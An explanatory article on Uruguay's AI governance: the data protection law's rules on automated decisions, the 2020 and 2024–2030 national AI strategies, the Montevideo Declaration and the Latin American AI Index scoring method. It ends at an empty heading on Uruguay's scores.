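# Uruguay's AI strategy and the 2024 Montevideo Declaration

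## Agesic, the data protection law and the first AI strategy

Uruguay, a country of about 3.5 million people, has had a government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2020. The policy began with a strategy for the state's own use of AI and widened into a national strategy for 2024–2030, which a 2023 law had called for. In October 2024, Uruguay hosted the regional summit at which ministers adopted the Montevideo Declaration on the ethics of AI. Agesic, the Presidency's agency for electronic government and the information and knowledge society, has led almost all of this work. It also drafted the 2008 data protection law, which established the right to challenge an automated decision.

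### Agesic's place in the state

Parliament created Agesic in 2005 through Law 17.930. The agency has technical autonomy but answers directly to the Presidency. Its general direction is set by a five-member honorary board made up of its executive director, a representative of the Presidency and three government appointees. *Agesic* (Aguirre, 2025), a history for the United Nations Development Programme, describes a remit that other countries in the region usually divide among several institutions. Agesic designs policy on digital government, cybersecurity, data and AI. It also writes technical standards, audits whether public bodies follow them, and runs shared systems such as the platform behind the national electronic health record.

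Three regulators sit inside Agesic and depend on its budget. The URCDP (Unidad Reguladora y de Control de Datos Personales) enforces the data protection law, the UAIP (Unidad de Acceso a la Información Pública) enforces the law on access to public information, and the UCE (Unidad de Certificación Electrónica) supervises electronic certification services, including digital signatures. A three-member council runs each regulator, and Agesic's executive director sits on all three councils. The official in charge of promoting AI across the state therefore also helps to govern the body that enforces the rules on the state's use of personal data. The 2008 law offers some protection by giving the other two members of the URCDP's council four-year terms and exempting them from orders on technical matters.

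Agesic's power to compel others depends on the legal instrument behind it. A strategy is a policy statement that commits the government politically, but a ministry that ignores it breaks no law. A decree, issued by the President acting with ministers, binds the administration and, where it fills in the details of a law, the private parties that law covers. A law needs a vote in parliament, can create rights and duties for everyone, and prevails over a decree that conflicts with it.

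Agesic wrote its information security policy as guidance for public bodies, and in 2009 Decree 452/009 required the Presidency and every ministry to adopt it, as Aguirre recounts. Parliament has sometimes made Agesic's guidance binding by statute. Article 59 of Law 20.075, in the text that the Presidencia de Uruguay published in 2022, requires public bodies to issue their certificates in digital form to Agesic's specifications. On AI, Agesic began with a strategy, which has less force than a decree or a statute.

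### The 2020 government strategy

Accounts of Uruguayan policy often date the first AI strategy to 2019, when it was drafted, but it became policy in 2020. That strategy, the Gobierno de Uruguay's *Estrategia de IA para el Gobierno Digital*, is undated but describes a national data science roadmap as still about to appear. Agesic's account in the Gobierno de Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030* dates the roadmap to 2019 and the strategy's approval to 2020.

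A working group of Agesic staff from technology, law, sociology and medicine wrote the strategy after studying Canada and Italy, which had also concentrated on AI in public services. The group also drew on five goals agreed in 2018 by the Digital 9, a group of governments that cooperate on digital policy. One of those goals was to give people meaningful explanations of automated decisions and a chance to contest them. The strategy's purpose is to promote and strengthen the responsible use of AI in public administration, in services to the public and internal work.

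The strategy opens with nine principles. AI should complement human abilities (purpose), serve the general interest without discriminatory bias, respect human rights, and be transparent. Every system must have an identifiable party who answers for what it does (responsibility), and humans must resolve any ethical dilemma it raises (ethics). Public bodies should use AI only where it adds value to a process. The last two principles, privacy by design and security, incorporate Uruguay's existing data protection principles and cybersecurity rules.

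Under the principles stand four pillars with eight objectives.

| Pillar | Objectives | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Map the organisations active in AI; define a governance model | A forum on AI in public administration; rules on roles and decisions; performance indicators; guidelines for impact analysis |
| Capacities | Train officials; share knowledge | A training programme for every body in the central administration; a space for exchanging good practice |
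| Use | Write technical guides; make algorithms transparent; plan for strategic sectors | Guides to choosing problems and tools; better data; standards for auditing and explaining decision algorithms; pilot projects |
| Digital citizenship | Build public awareness and trust | Campaigns on what AI is and how the state uses it; help for people in knowing and exercising their digital rights |

Transparency is the most demanding of the nine principles in the 2020 strategy. Public bodies are to make available their algorithms, training data and test results, and to disclose every process that uses AI. The strategy also concedes that AI results can be opaque, and that the administration will have to decide how much opacity it can accept, including from proprietary software. Agesic's *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica* (2024) advise that, for a system with personal data and proprietary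 code, a general explanation of both can be enough, without publishing either. This is sensible for privacy, but it weakens the 2020 commitment on source code.

The largest omission is the private sector. The strategy describes companies as partners, sources of data and places to learn from, but none of its principles or actions governs how a bank, an insurer or a private hospital uses AI. It also includes no actions on computing infrastructure or employment, both of which the later national strategy covered. It does not name the "strategic sectors" and sets no deadlines, budget or responsible body for individual actions. Its one numerical target, training for 100% of central administration bodies, has no date.

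That makes delivery hard to judge, and most of the evidence for it comes from 2024. That year Agesic opened an Observatory of AI in the State, with a first survey of AI uses in public bodies and the transparency recommendations already mentioned. The 2020 strategy had included plans for an observatory and guides of this kind, but the immediate impetus was a separate commitment in Uruguay's open government plan for 2021–2024. The observatory relies on public bodies to report their own systems, which Agesic invites but does not require them to do. The milestones Agesic lists in the national strategy include no results for the training target, the governance model or the sector plans. Agesic had begun to revise the strategy in June 2023, and the government's digital agenda of that year still listed an institutional framework for AI as a goal.

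The strategy also set up no procedure for people to contest a decision, despite the Digital 9 goal. Uruguayans have to use the data protection law to do so.

### What the data protection law requires of AI

Law 18.331, the Gobierno de Uruguay's *Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2008), does not mention AI but applies to it through its definitions of personal data and processing. Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, and processing includes any systematic operation on such data, automated or not. A Gobierno de Uruguay guide for businesses gives a person's image, voice and bank account number as examples of personal data. The law applies to both public and private bodies, so it covers much of what the 2020 government strategy did not. Agesic treats it as part of the country's AI rules, listing it first under "AI and data" in its *Agenda Digital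 Uruguay 2025* slides.

The data protection law left detailed regulations to a decree. Article 49 gave the executive 180 days from August 2008 to issue them, but the general decree, 414/009, came on 31 August 2009, more than six months late.

Articles 5 to 12 contain seven principles, and each has a consequence for anyone who builds or uses an AI system:

- **Legality.** The controller, meaning whoever decides what the data are for, must register the database and may not use it to violate human rights.
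- **Accuracy.** Data must be truthful, up to date and not excessive for their purpose.
- **Purpose.** Nobody may reuse data for an incompatible purpose, which limits the training of models on old records.
- **Consent.** Processing needs free, prior, express and informed consent, with exceptions.
- **Security.** The controller must guard against loss, alteration and unauthorised access.
- **Confidentiality.** Those who lawfully obtain data must keep them to their normal business.
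- **Accountability.** Controllers answer for breaches, as do the processors who handle data on their behalf, and both must be able to show that their safeguards work.

Consent is a weaker check on AI than its place in the list suggests, because a public body doesn't need it for data it collects to perform its functions, and a company doesn't need it for data required by a contract with the person. These two exceptions cover much of the scoring that could harm people. In those cases, protection has to come from the principles of purpose, accuracy and accountability.

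Law 19.670 of October 2018 established the current accountability rules and brought Uruguayan law closer to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as PwC's *Vía Rápida* (2018) explained to clients. Since then, Article 12 has required measures such as privacy by design and data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the risks to people before it starts processing their data. Decree 64/020 of February 2020 sets out the details and requires an assessment when an organisation plans to profile people's finances or reliability. An amendment of December 2020 requires one whenever an organisation processes biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint used to identify someone. The 2018 law also requires a data protection officer in public bodies and in private firms that process large volumes of data or deal mainly in sensitive data. The officer advises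 on compliance and is the URCDP's contact inside the organisation.

Article 16, whose current wording dates from December 2010, comes closest to a rule on AI decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects and significantly affects them if it is based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of their personality, "such as their work performance, credit, reliability, conduct". They can challenge an administrative act or private decision that assesses their behaviour based solely on data processing that produces a profile of them. They can also obtain the assessment criteria and the program used from the controller.

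Until the end of 2022, people could get that information only after challenging a decision. Law 20.075 changed this from 1 January 2023. According to *Modificaciones a la Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, a note by the law firm Andersen, Article 62 obliges controllers to explain the criteria, procedures and technology before they process the data, and to tell people about their Article 16 right. Article 63 let the URCDP set the criteria and procedures that organisations must follow in automated processing covered by Article 16, so the regulator could write binding rules for scoring systems without returning to parliament.

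No URCDP resolution laying down such criteria has come to light up to 2026, though one may exist. The regulator did contribute to Agesic's 2024 transparency recommendations, which are advisory. The URCDP's *Resolución N° 8 2025* (2025) concerns a meeting of the Ibero-American data protection network, which has a working group on generative AI, and the URCDP's *Resolución N° 21 2025* (2025) concerns an invitation to a conference on privacy and AI in Rio de Janeiro. A December 2025 decree on controlled test environments, where organisations can try out new technology under supervision, also gave the URCDP a seat on the technical committee that Agesic chairs, according to the text from the Presidencia de Uruguay.

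Without criteria from the regulator, public bodies have Agesic's lenient reading of the law to guide them. The 2024 recommendations suggest a short web notice for each AI system, giving its name, the problem it addresses, the process it supports, the technology and the public affected. Agesic counts such a notice as compliance with the new duty to inform, even though the listed items don't include the assessment criteria, which a person with a low score would most want to know.

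### A refusal based on an automated score

Suppose a bank uses a program to predict whether loan applicants will default, and rejects an applicant whose score falls below a cut-off without any employee looking at the file. Under the 2022 amendment, the bank should have explained how it would assess the application, and with what technology, when it collected the data.

After the refusal the applicant can make several demands, all of them addressed to the bank as controller and not to the firm that sold it the software:

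1. A copy of everything the bank holds on the applicant, within five working days, in plain language and free of charge once every six months (Article 14).
2. Correction of any errors, also within five working days (Article 15).
3. The criteria of assessment and the program behind the decision (Article 16).

The applicant can also challenge the refusal itself, but Article 16 sets no deadline, names no authority to hear the challenge and does not require a human to decide again.

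The bank could argue that declining to lend leaves the applicant's legal position unchanged, so the decision has no "legal effects". But the article lists credit by name, and the right to challenge extends to "private decisions" without repeating the condition about legal effects. The "sole basis" condition is a more serious obstacle to the claim. If a loan officer reviews each file and signs the refusal, the bank can maintain that the score was only one element of the decision. The URCDP could use its new power to clarify how much review is enough to take a decision outside the article.

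If a ministry had refused a benefit on the same kind of score, the applicant's case would be stronger on one point, because refusing a benefit is an administrative act with clear legal effects. The "sole basis" condition would still apply. Bodies that fill in Agesic's reporting form for the observatory state whether and how a person takes part in the final decision, so a candid answer gives the applicant useful evidence.

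If the bank or ministry does not respond, the applicant has two options. One is habeas data, a fast court action to see or correct one's own data. The judge calls a hearing within three days of the claim and rules there or within the next 24 hours, barring exceptional cases, and the losing side has at most fifteen days to comply. The law lists refusal of access and refusal of correction as grounds. Article 40 applies the same procedure to actions over any right in the law, so the applicant can argue that it also covers an Article 16 claim. Even so, habeas data is more likely to get the applicant information than the loan.

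The other route is a complaint to the URCDP, which can demand documents and programs, issue warnings, impose fines of up to 500,000 indexed units (an inflation-linked unit of account) and suspend a database for five days. It can also ask the courts to close a database. A complaint may take much longer than a lawsuit. The URCDP's *Resolución N° 42 2025* (2025), on a complaint against the state bank BROU unrelated to AI, is dated 19 December 2025 but has a file number from 2024.

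### Systems outside the law

Law 18.331 does not cover AI systems that process no personal data, however much depends on their results. The national strategy mentions several such systems in use in Uruguay, which detect weeds, schedule irrigation or manage the output of renewable energy. Most of the law's restrictions also do not apply to data that nobody can link to a person. The law exempts databases for public security, defence or the investigation of crime as well, although Article 25 still limits what the police and armed forces may process without consent to what their legal duties strictly require.

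The access to information law (Law 18.381) lets people ask about a public body's system even when it uses no personal data. Agesic's recommendations treat everything about public bodies' algorithms as public in principle, so anyone can ask how a system works, even if it hasn't affected them. Public bodies do use exceptions. In October 2025 the state power company UTE withheld part of its internal rules on generative AI because its technology managers thought disclosure could expose vulnerabilities. The UAIP's *Resolución Número 258/025* (2025), of 26 December, deals with that decision. Neither this law nor the data protection law covers a private company's irrigation model.

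## The legal mandate, the UNESCO assessment and the national strategy

When Agesic began revising the 2020 government strategy in June 2023, it had no clear mandate to plan beyond the public administration. Javier Barreiro, who had promoted the 2020 strategy as Agesic's technology director, raised this at a meeting of invited experts on 30 June. According to Agesic's *Mesa de referentes calificados* (2023), he recalled that the first drafters had considered a wider scope but decided against it because the agency's powers were limited and the task was complex. He said a strategy for the whole country would require reviewing those powers. He also called governance the unfinished part of the 2020 strategy.

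Parliament dealt with the question of scope four months later, in two articles of a long budget law.

### Articles 74 and 75 of Law 20.212

Article 74, of 6 November 2023, charges Agesic with designing and developing a national AI strategy "based on international standards, in the public and private spheres", as quoted in the Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030*. Agesic also had to align the strategy with a national data strategy and include the principles of the data protection law. It therefore drafted the two strategies together. The data strategy, the Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Datos del Uruguay 2030*, covers the quality, sharing and opening of the data that AI systems need.

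Under Article 74, Agesic set up the Strategic Committee for AI and Data, made up of public bodies, to coordinate the work. In a 2025 presentation, Agesic's Maximiliano Maneiro also listed the state AI observatory and a report to Parliament among the article's results.

A mandate to design a strategy for private companies does not include the power to inspect or fine them. This limit is implicit in the national strategy, which includes an action to adjust the powers of public bodies so that they can supervise AI and offer people an effective way to complain.

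Article 75 concerns regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled test environments. A company that takes part learns which rules apply to its product, and the regulator sees how the product behaves before writing general rules. The national strategy includes an action to promote these environments, along with "innovation hubs". That action led to a binding text, the December 2025 decree regulating sandboxes, which came two years after the law.

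Agesic sent its report to Parliament in June 2024. Other public bodies helped write it, and academics and civil society contributed. The recommendations fall under three headings: institutions and governance; ethics, human rights and democracy; and responsible innovation. The national strategy takes up all three. It has a set of actions on institutions, covers ethics, human rights and democracy in its principles and its actions on regulation, and addresses responsible innovation through a separate principle and the sandboxes. The strategy also includes an action to identify gaps in the law, so Agesic evidently did not regard the June report as a complete diagnosis.

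### How the UNESCO assessment works

The 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a long questionnaire that assesses how well prepared a country is to apply the recommendation. Under UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), an independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment in each country, supported by a national team with members from UNESCO, the government, universities, civil society and companies. In Uruguay, UNESCO's consultant was Carolina Aguerre, who also took part in the expert meeting of June 2023.

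After some general questions, such as whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them, the RAM covers five dimensions:

- **Legal and regulatory:** AI policy, data protection, procurement, access to information, and the means of holding someone to account.
- **Social and cultural:** equality, public trust, the environment, health and culture.
- **Scientific and educational:** research spending and output, AI talent, and what schools and universities teach.
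- **Economic:** the labour market, company spending on AI services, and high-tech exports.
- **Technical and infrastructural:** internet access and speed, data centres, technical standards and the quality of official statistics.

Some answers are figures from existing international datasets. Others require judgement, and for many laws and policies the RAM includes a question about whether anyone has assessed their effectiveness. The result is a country report with a roadmap of institutions to build or strengthen. UNESCO does not use the reports to rank countries. A government can repeat the assessment later to measure its progress.

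UNESCO's instructions for the RAM call for high-level political support, and officials sit on the national team, so it is not an outside audit. In Uruguay, UNESCO was also involved in the policy it was assessing. Together with CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, it gave technical help with the national strategy, and its specialists helped run discussion groups for the revision. This gave the assessors direct access to the drafters, but also a stake in the result. Before Uruguay's report came out, a UNESCO expert told the website of the Latin American AI Index, a regional ranking, that UNESCO was already using Chile and Uruguay as global examples.

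UNESCO published its Uruguay report in October 2024, after Agesic had put its draft strategy out for consultation. The assessment behind the report was part of the first stage of the revision, when Agesic also used a CAF tool to analyse the country's institutions. The final strategy bases its principles on the UNESCO recommendation and a similar one from the OECD. It does not link any of its actions to a particular finding in UNESCO's assessment, so readers cannot tell from the strategy which of UNESCO's recommendations Agesic accepted.

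### The dialogue tables and the consultation

The second stage consisted of seven dialogue tables and discussion groups with children and adolescents. The tables drew more than 300 people from over 40 state institutions, 45 private organisations, 11 civil society organisations, universities and other groups. State bodies were prominent. Agesic's *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023) lists sixteen participants from the state insurer BSE at the opening table, held on 28 June and 6 July 2023, and eight from all the organisations classed as civil society. Later meetings brought in women who work in technology and people from film and the arts.

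Agesic then checked with the institutions concerned whether the proposals were feasible and wrote a first draft. A public consultation from 16 September to 21 October 2024 drew 28 submissions from 17 contributors: six private organisations, six individuals, four civil society organisations and one multilateral body. Agesic divided the submissions into 78 contributions and adopted 63% of them, or about 49, wholly or in part. It promised to include others in the later implementation plan.

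The 63% is a respectable share, but it includes partial adoptions, and a change of wording counts the same as a new commitment. The strategy doesn't list the contributions Agesic rejected, so the reports on the 2023 tables give a better idea of what participants wanted and did not get.

Several of them wanted a strategy that people could check. Ana Tuduri of Data Uruguay, a civil society group, asked for measurable objectives, a responsible body for every measure and openness about funding. Adrián Rosso of the state employment training institute, INEFOP, found the 2020 text too general and asked for specific targets. María Inés Fariello of the Universidad de la República wanted funding, named people in charge and audits of algorithms. The national strategy includes a future action on audits, but it contains no funding and leaves targets and responsibilities to the implementation plan.

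María Eugenia Corti, from Montevideo's city government, asked for a concise text setting out rules that public bodies must follow when introducing AI. The strategy contains no such rules, although the decree being prepared in 2026 may include some.

Participants at two dialogue tables proposed a national seal for AI. Barreiro saw it as a way for Uruguayan firms to stand out abroad, as the country's call centres had done in Europe with quality standards. Vera Babat of the software company Abstracta wanted a seal for ethical and responsible use, with auditable standards, according to Agesic's *Mesa de diálogo Colectivo Mujeres IT* (2023). Juan Pablo Pignataro of the state telecoms company ANTEL liked the idea but warned that the requirements could hold back innovation. The conclusions of the expert meeting included the seal, but the final strategy has only general actions on audits and on encouraging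 ethical principles in companies.

Women from the technology sector also asked the state to guarantee that people, especially older people, could deal with a human when a service used AI. The strategy's plan for AI in public bodies includes alternative service channels. This only partly meets the request, because these channels need not be staffed by people and the measure does not cover private services.

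### Ten principles and seventy actions

The government approved the national strategy in November 2024. Its ten principles apply to public and private bodies:

1. AI should serve people's wellbeing and sustainable development.
2. It should strengthen democracy, including free expression and fair elections.
3. It must respect human dignity and rights.
4. It must not discriminate, whether through a biased algorithm or through people's tendency to trust a machine too much.
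5. It must protect personal data from the design stage on.
6. Those responsible must be open about its use and explain results well enough for people to challenge them.
7. Someone must answer for each system, and auditors must be able to trace its data.
8. Systems must be reliable and secure, and recover from failures and attacks.
9. Innovation should be responsible and safe.
10. Government, companies, academics, technical experts and civil society should all take part in governing AI.

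The actions come under three axes, with twelve lines of action between them.

| Axis | Lines of action | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions; regulatory frameworks; international coordination | 20 |
| Capacities | Infrastructure; data; cybersecurity; talent | 18 |
| Sustainable development | Economic sectors; research and innovation; society; public management; employment | 32 |

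The total of 70 is slightly inflated because the revision of the national cybersecurity framework to cover AI and a training plan for state employees each appear under two axes.

The largest capacity-building project is a central AI infrastructure open to every state body. Agesic also plans datasets that reflect Uruguay's culture and institutions, so that developers can train models on them. The third axis includes support for small and medium-sized firms, studies of how AI will affect jobs, and talks with employers and unions. The strategy acknowledges that infrastructure is a serious challenge for a country with Uruguay's economy and budget.

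Nearly all the actions that could change people's rights are in the strategy's line on regulatory frameworks. It begins with a risk-based approach, in which duties increase with the harm a system could do. At the expert meeting, Pignataro had recommended the European version, in which risk depends on what a system is used for and not on how transparent its algorithm is. The strategy is less specific, allowing for binding rules, self-regulation or a mixture of the two, and for requirements that vary with the layer of technology and the role of each organisation. It mentions high-risk systems without defining them, so a hospital or bank cannot use it to tell whether its own system would count as one.

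Another action is to decide, by national consensus, which uses of AI are unacceptable because of their effect on people's rights, and to consider prohibitions or temporary moratoria. The strategy lists no uses for either measure and sets out no procedure for reaching consensus. A general ban on a private use would need an act of Parliament, because Article 10 of Uruguay's constitution leaves people free to do what the law does not prohibit.

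On public security, the strategy aims to balance innovation in policing with civil and political rights. It does not mention facial recognition or any other specific technique, and it sets no minimum standard, which leaves the police wide discretion. This is among the strategy's weakest passages, because the data protection law largely exempts security databases.

Agesic intends to create models for auditing AI systems in the public and private sectors, to supervise standards and quality. But audits would be compulsory only where later regulation required them.

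Public procurement is the most promising of these actions, because the state could carry it out through its own contracts. The planned policy would apply the ethical principles to the AI that public bodies develop, buy and use, and the strategy allows for changes to procurement rules where the policy needs them. A ministry could then require suppliers by contract to disclose test results or accept an audit, even if no law required this of the whole industry. Fariello had raised the underlying problem in 2023, urging caution with outside algorithms trained on unknown data.

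The third principle requires a human to supervise the results whenever AI makes or supports a decision, and someone to check their reliability before acting on them. This goes further than Article 16 of the data protection law, which does not require a human to decide again. Yet none of the 70 actions addresses how to put this supervision into practice. The strategy does not establish what a reviewer must look at, how much time a review needs, or whether the reviewer must have the power to overrule the system. Without such rules, an official could approve every score unread and still count as a supervisor, even though the fourth principle warns against such excessive trust.

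### The strategy's legal force

According to the strategy, the principles "create no new legal obligation" beyond those already in Uruguayan law. They specify minimum measures and practices for carrying out existing duties. For example, a bank must protect its customers' data because Law 18.331 requires it to, and the strategy adds nothing a court could enforce on its own. For companies' wider human rights responsibilities, the strategy relies on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are also not binding. Under them, firms should examine their impact on people and remedy the harm they cause.

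Uruguay has described the strategy more boldly abroad. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2030* (2025), which Uruguay's contact point added, says the strategy "sets rules for how AI should be developed and used". This is accurate if "rules" means guidance, but wrong if it means legal duties.

UNESCO's RAM questionnaire includes questions about national AI strategies, so it is a fair test of the strategy as a plan. The answers below come from applying those questions to the final text and are not UNESCO's own.

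| Question in the RAM | Answer for the national strategy |
|---|---|
| Does it cover ethics and human rights? | Yes, throughout the ten principles |
| Did different groups help to shape it? | Yes, through the dialogue tables and the consultation |
| Does it include a detailed implementation plan? | No, the plan was to follow |
| Does a dedicated body lead implementation? | Not settled: defining the governance model is one of the actions |
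| Does it allocate a budget to its measures? | No |
| Does it require impact assessments before use in certain domains? | No, it contains an action to create the tools for them |
| Does it provide for monitoring and evaluation? | Yes, with six-monthly reports and a mid-term review |

The strategy does well on values and participation but badly on delivery. Everything missing from the second half of the table depended on the implementation plan, which was to set deadlines, responsible institutions, specific targets and indicators. Each institution would then report on its actions every six months through a public monitoring tool. The strategy gives no date for the plan. Uruguayans elected a new president in the same month the strategy was approved, so turning it into a plan was largely left to the government that took office in March 2025.

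Neither the plan nor any six-monthly report is known to have been published as of December 2026. The best evidence is Agesic's web page on its AI and data work, *Inteligencia Artificial y Datos*. In November 2025, a year after approval, the page listed both strategies, the committee's minutes, the June 2024 report and the UNESCO assessment, but no implementation plan or progress reports. These could have been published elsewhere or in 2026. In *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Observatory* (2025), Uruguay's contact point at the OECD described monitoring the two strategies as a task of the state observatory, so Agesic may have been tracking progress without publishing the promised reports.

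Some work has gone ahead anyway, including the decree on test environments. Digital Watch's *Uruguay launches Latin America's first national AI ethics business council* reports that UNESCO has also backed a council where Uruguayan companies, universities and authorities discuss the ethics of AI. The council fits the action on ethical principles in the private sector. But none of the 70 actions has a due date, so without a plan, nobody outside government can tell whether one is late.

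### For and against a flexible strategy

Gastón Milano, technology manager at the software company Genexus, told the expert meeting in 2023 that whatever the drafters wrote about 2030 would probably turn out to be wrong. That is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of a six-year strategy. Gonzalo Arzúa of the state social security bank, BPS, also wanted a text loose enough for public bodies to change course and take opportunities. Pignataro said that rules for the state alone would put ANTEL at a disadvantage because it competes with private companies.

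A small country has further reasons to wait. It can see how larger jurisdictions' rules work and adapt the ones that succeed. Sandboxes can supply local evidence, and separate rules for health, education or finance can fit each sector's risks better than one general law. The data protection law already covers much of the private sector, so people would have some protection during a delay.

The argument is much weaker for questions that do not depend on how the technology develops. Uruguay could have decided in 2024 who hears complaints about automated decisions and whether a person must reconsider those decisions. These are choices about institutions and rights, and the same rules would suit a simple credit score as well as the newest model. Delay also creates a risk for companies, which may invest in a system without knowing whether a later rule will restrict it.

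The need for flexibility does not explain the missing deadlines either. Agesic could have given one ministry until the end of 2025 to propose which uses of AI to prohibit, and left it free to propose none. The 2020 strategy also lacked deadlines, and participants in the revision complained about that.

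## The Montevideo Declaration and Uruguay's place in the regional index

Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean met in Montevideo on 3–4 October 2024 and adopted a declaration on AI governance. Agesic organised the meeting with UNESCO and CAF, which were also advising it on the draft national strategy. Agesic's consultation on the draft was still open at the time. The summit was the second in a series on AI ethics that began in Chile a year earlier. It put Uruguay in charge of the working group that was to continue the process between summits.

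### From Santiago to Montevideo

Two documents are known as the Montevideo Declaration. Researchers issued the first on 10 March 2023 at Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting. It committed no government to anything, but seven months later, in Santiago, ministers credited it in footnotes to the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) as the basis for two passages. One calls for Latin Americans to take part in research and development, not just supply raw data and low-value annotation. The other concerns respecting cultural and other differences without reinforcing stereotypes or deepening inequality.

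At the Santiago summit on 23–24 October 2023, the region's ministers discussed AI ethics as a group for the first time. They agreed to start examining whether their countries needed new AI laws. They also set up a working group, led by Chile, as a step towards a regional intergovernmental AI council. Each country promised to name a contact person, and Chile was to call a working meeting in the first half of 2024.

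Colombia then hosted a separate ministerial summit in Cartagena on 8–9 August 2024, partly to shape the region's contribution to the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement due that September. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) lists the 17 participants: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Guatemala, Guyana, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, the Dominican Republic, Suriname and Uruguay. Their commitments were mostly to exchange knowledge and good practice. They also recognised the Santiago process and expected the Montevideo summit to consolidate the work of both meetings.

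The Montevideo text does not list the countries that endorsed it. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reports that 20 countries participated and unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host. No list of the 20 is known to be public, so it is hard to establish which governments endorsed the declaration.

### What the ministers resolved

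Most of the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) concerns procedure. It contains four main decisions:

- **Roadmap.** Ministers approved a regional work plan for 2024–2025, as a means of strengthening technical and political dialogue between countries.
- **Working group.** They made the group created in Santiago a forum for permanent dialogue. It was to write its own terms of reference, coordinate work on the roadmap and propose revisions.
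- **Annual summits.** Ministers were to meet every year to discuss regional policy and follow up the roadmap.
- **Leadership.** Uruguay took over the working group from Chile, along with the task of settling its procedures.

UNESCO and CAF offered to serve as the group's technical secretariat and to give technical and financial help.

The roadmap has five priority areas: AI governance, including regulation; skills and jobs; vulnerable groups; the environment, including climate change; and infrastructure. Each area has its own products and activities, but the declaration does not list them, so the public cannot use it to check whether the governments did what they had planned.

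The declaration also preserves "the power of each country to establish its policies" in line with its own needs, laws and treaties. This clause is in the preamble, which also recognizes the importance of regional and global governance. The clause has little practical effect, because none of the resolutions requires a government to pass a law, spend a set amount or meet a deadline at home. Uruguay could therefore finish its own strategy as it saw fit.

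The ministers were less ambitious in some respects than they had been in Santiago. The working group was originally a step towards an intergovernmental council, but the Montevideo text does not mention a council. It also does not repeat the commitment to examine whether new laws were needed, although the roadmap's area on governance and regulation may have included such work. A permanent forum, which has no authority over its members, is easier to agree on than a council.

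### The late third summit

Under the annual rule, the third summit was due in 2025. It took place in Santo Domingo on 25–26 June 2026, more than 20 months after Montevideo. By then the first roadmap had been out of date for about six months, and ministers had missed the meeting where they were supposed to review it. No public explanation for the delay is known.

There is little evidence of what the first roadmap delivered. According to an OECD analyst's summary, the *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) credits it with progress in developing "regional instruments" for AI governance, but the summary doesn't name any. The ministers described the new roadmap as a move from planning to implementation, which suggests that the first one produced mainly plans. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) credits the Santiago and Montevideo declarations with laying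 the foundation for the 2026 agenda. This fairly describes their political role, but UNESCO is one of the sponsors, and its account does not show that any product was finished.

The 2026–2027 roadmap keeps the same five areas but has a 12-month timetable and a public list of products:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI;
- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation incidents;
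- an open online course on bringing a gender perspective into AI policy;
- a regional standard for data infrastructure;
- studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes.

The working group became a permanent coordinating body, responsible for monitoring the roadmap and updating its products. Ministers also committed again to annual summits. These are improvements because anyone can check in mid-2027 whether the playbook or the course exists.

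Disinformation is the most prominent new topic. Luciana Benotti of Argentina's National University of Córdoba told SciDev.Net for *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information produced by generative AI. If she is right, the specialists can help governments respond to false stories but cannot give them a reliable automatic detector. Federico Lecumberry of Uruguay's Universidad de la República welcomed the group but noted that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the 2026 agreement. Ministers in Montevideo had presented the roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty".

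Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that the number of documents matters less than how many countries turn their commitments into public policy. By this measure, Uruguay's national strategy cannot count as a success for the Montevideo Declaration, because Agesic published a draft before the ministers met.

### How the index is built

The Latin American AI Index (ILIA, from its Spanish initials) compares how well prepared countries are for AI, how much they use it and how they govern it. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, launched it in 2023. ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025) reports that ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, co-produced the third edition, which came out on 3 October 2025 with support from a European Union programme. That edition covers 19 countries and uses more than 100 sub-indicators, according to ECLAC's *Latin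 America and the Caribbean Accelerate the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*.

The sub-indicators feed into three dimensions. "Enabling factors" covers infrastructure, data and human talent. "Research, development and adoption" covers scientific work, innovation and software, and AI use by industry, government and the public. "Governance" covers strategy and institutions, international links, and regulation.

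Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, explain the calculation. They collect a value for each country and, where size matters, adjust it for population or a similar factor. They fill gaps with estimates, using related indicators or the figure for a country with similar income per head. They then convert the value *x* to a scale from 0 to 100:

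score = 100 × (*x* − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

For costs and delays, where less is better, the scale runs the other way. A simple average of sub-indicators gives each indicator, and weights combine the indicators into a score for each dimension. The total is 40% enabling factors, 35% research, development and adoption, and 25% governance. For Uruguay in 2025:

0.40 × 64.83 + 0.35 × 48.48 + 0.25 × 77.67 = 62.32

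A score of 100 on this scale means the best result in the region, which may not be high by world standards. For instance, 34% of Uruguay's mobile subscribers use generative AI apps, which earns 100 points because no other country in the index has a higher share. If another country overtook it, Uruguay's score would fall even if its own use stayed the same.

Many of the governance scores depend on interpreting laws and policy documents, which involves more judgement than counting internet users. A committee of 70 advisers from 18 countries helps check the data. CENIA is a Chilean institution and Chile has led every edition, but outsiders can recalculate the totals from the published weights and scores.

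### Uruguay's scores from 2023 to 2026

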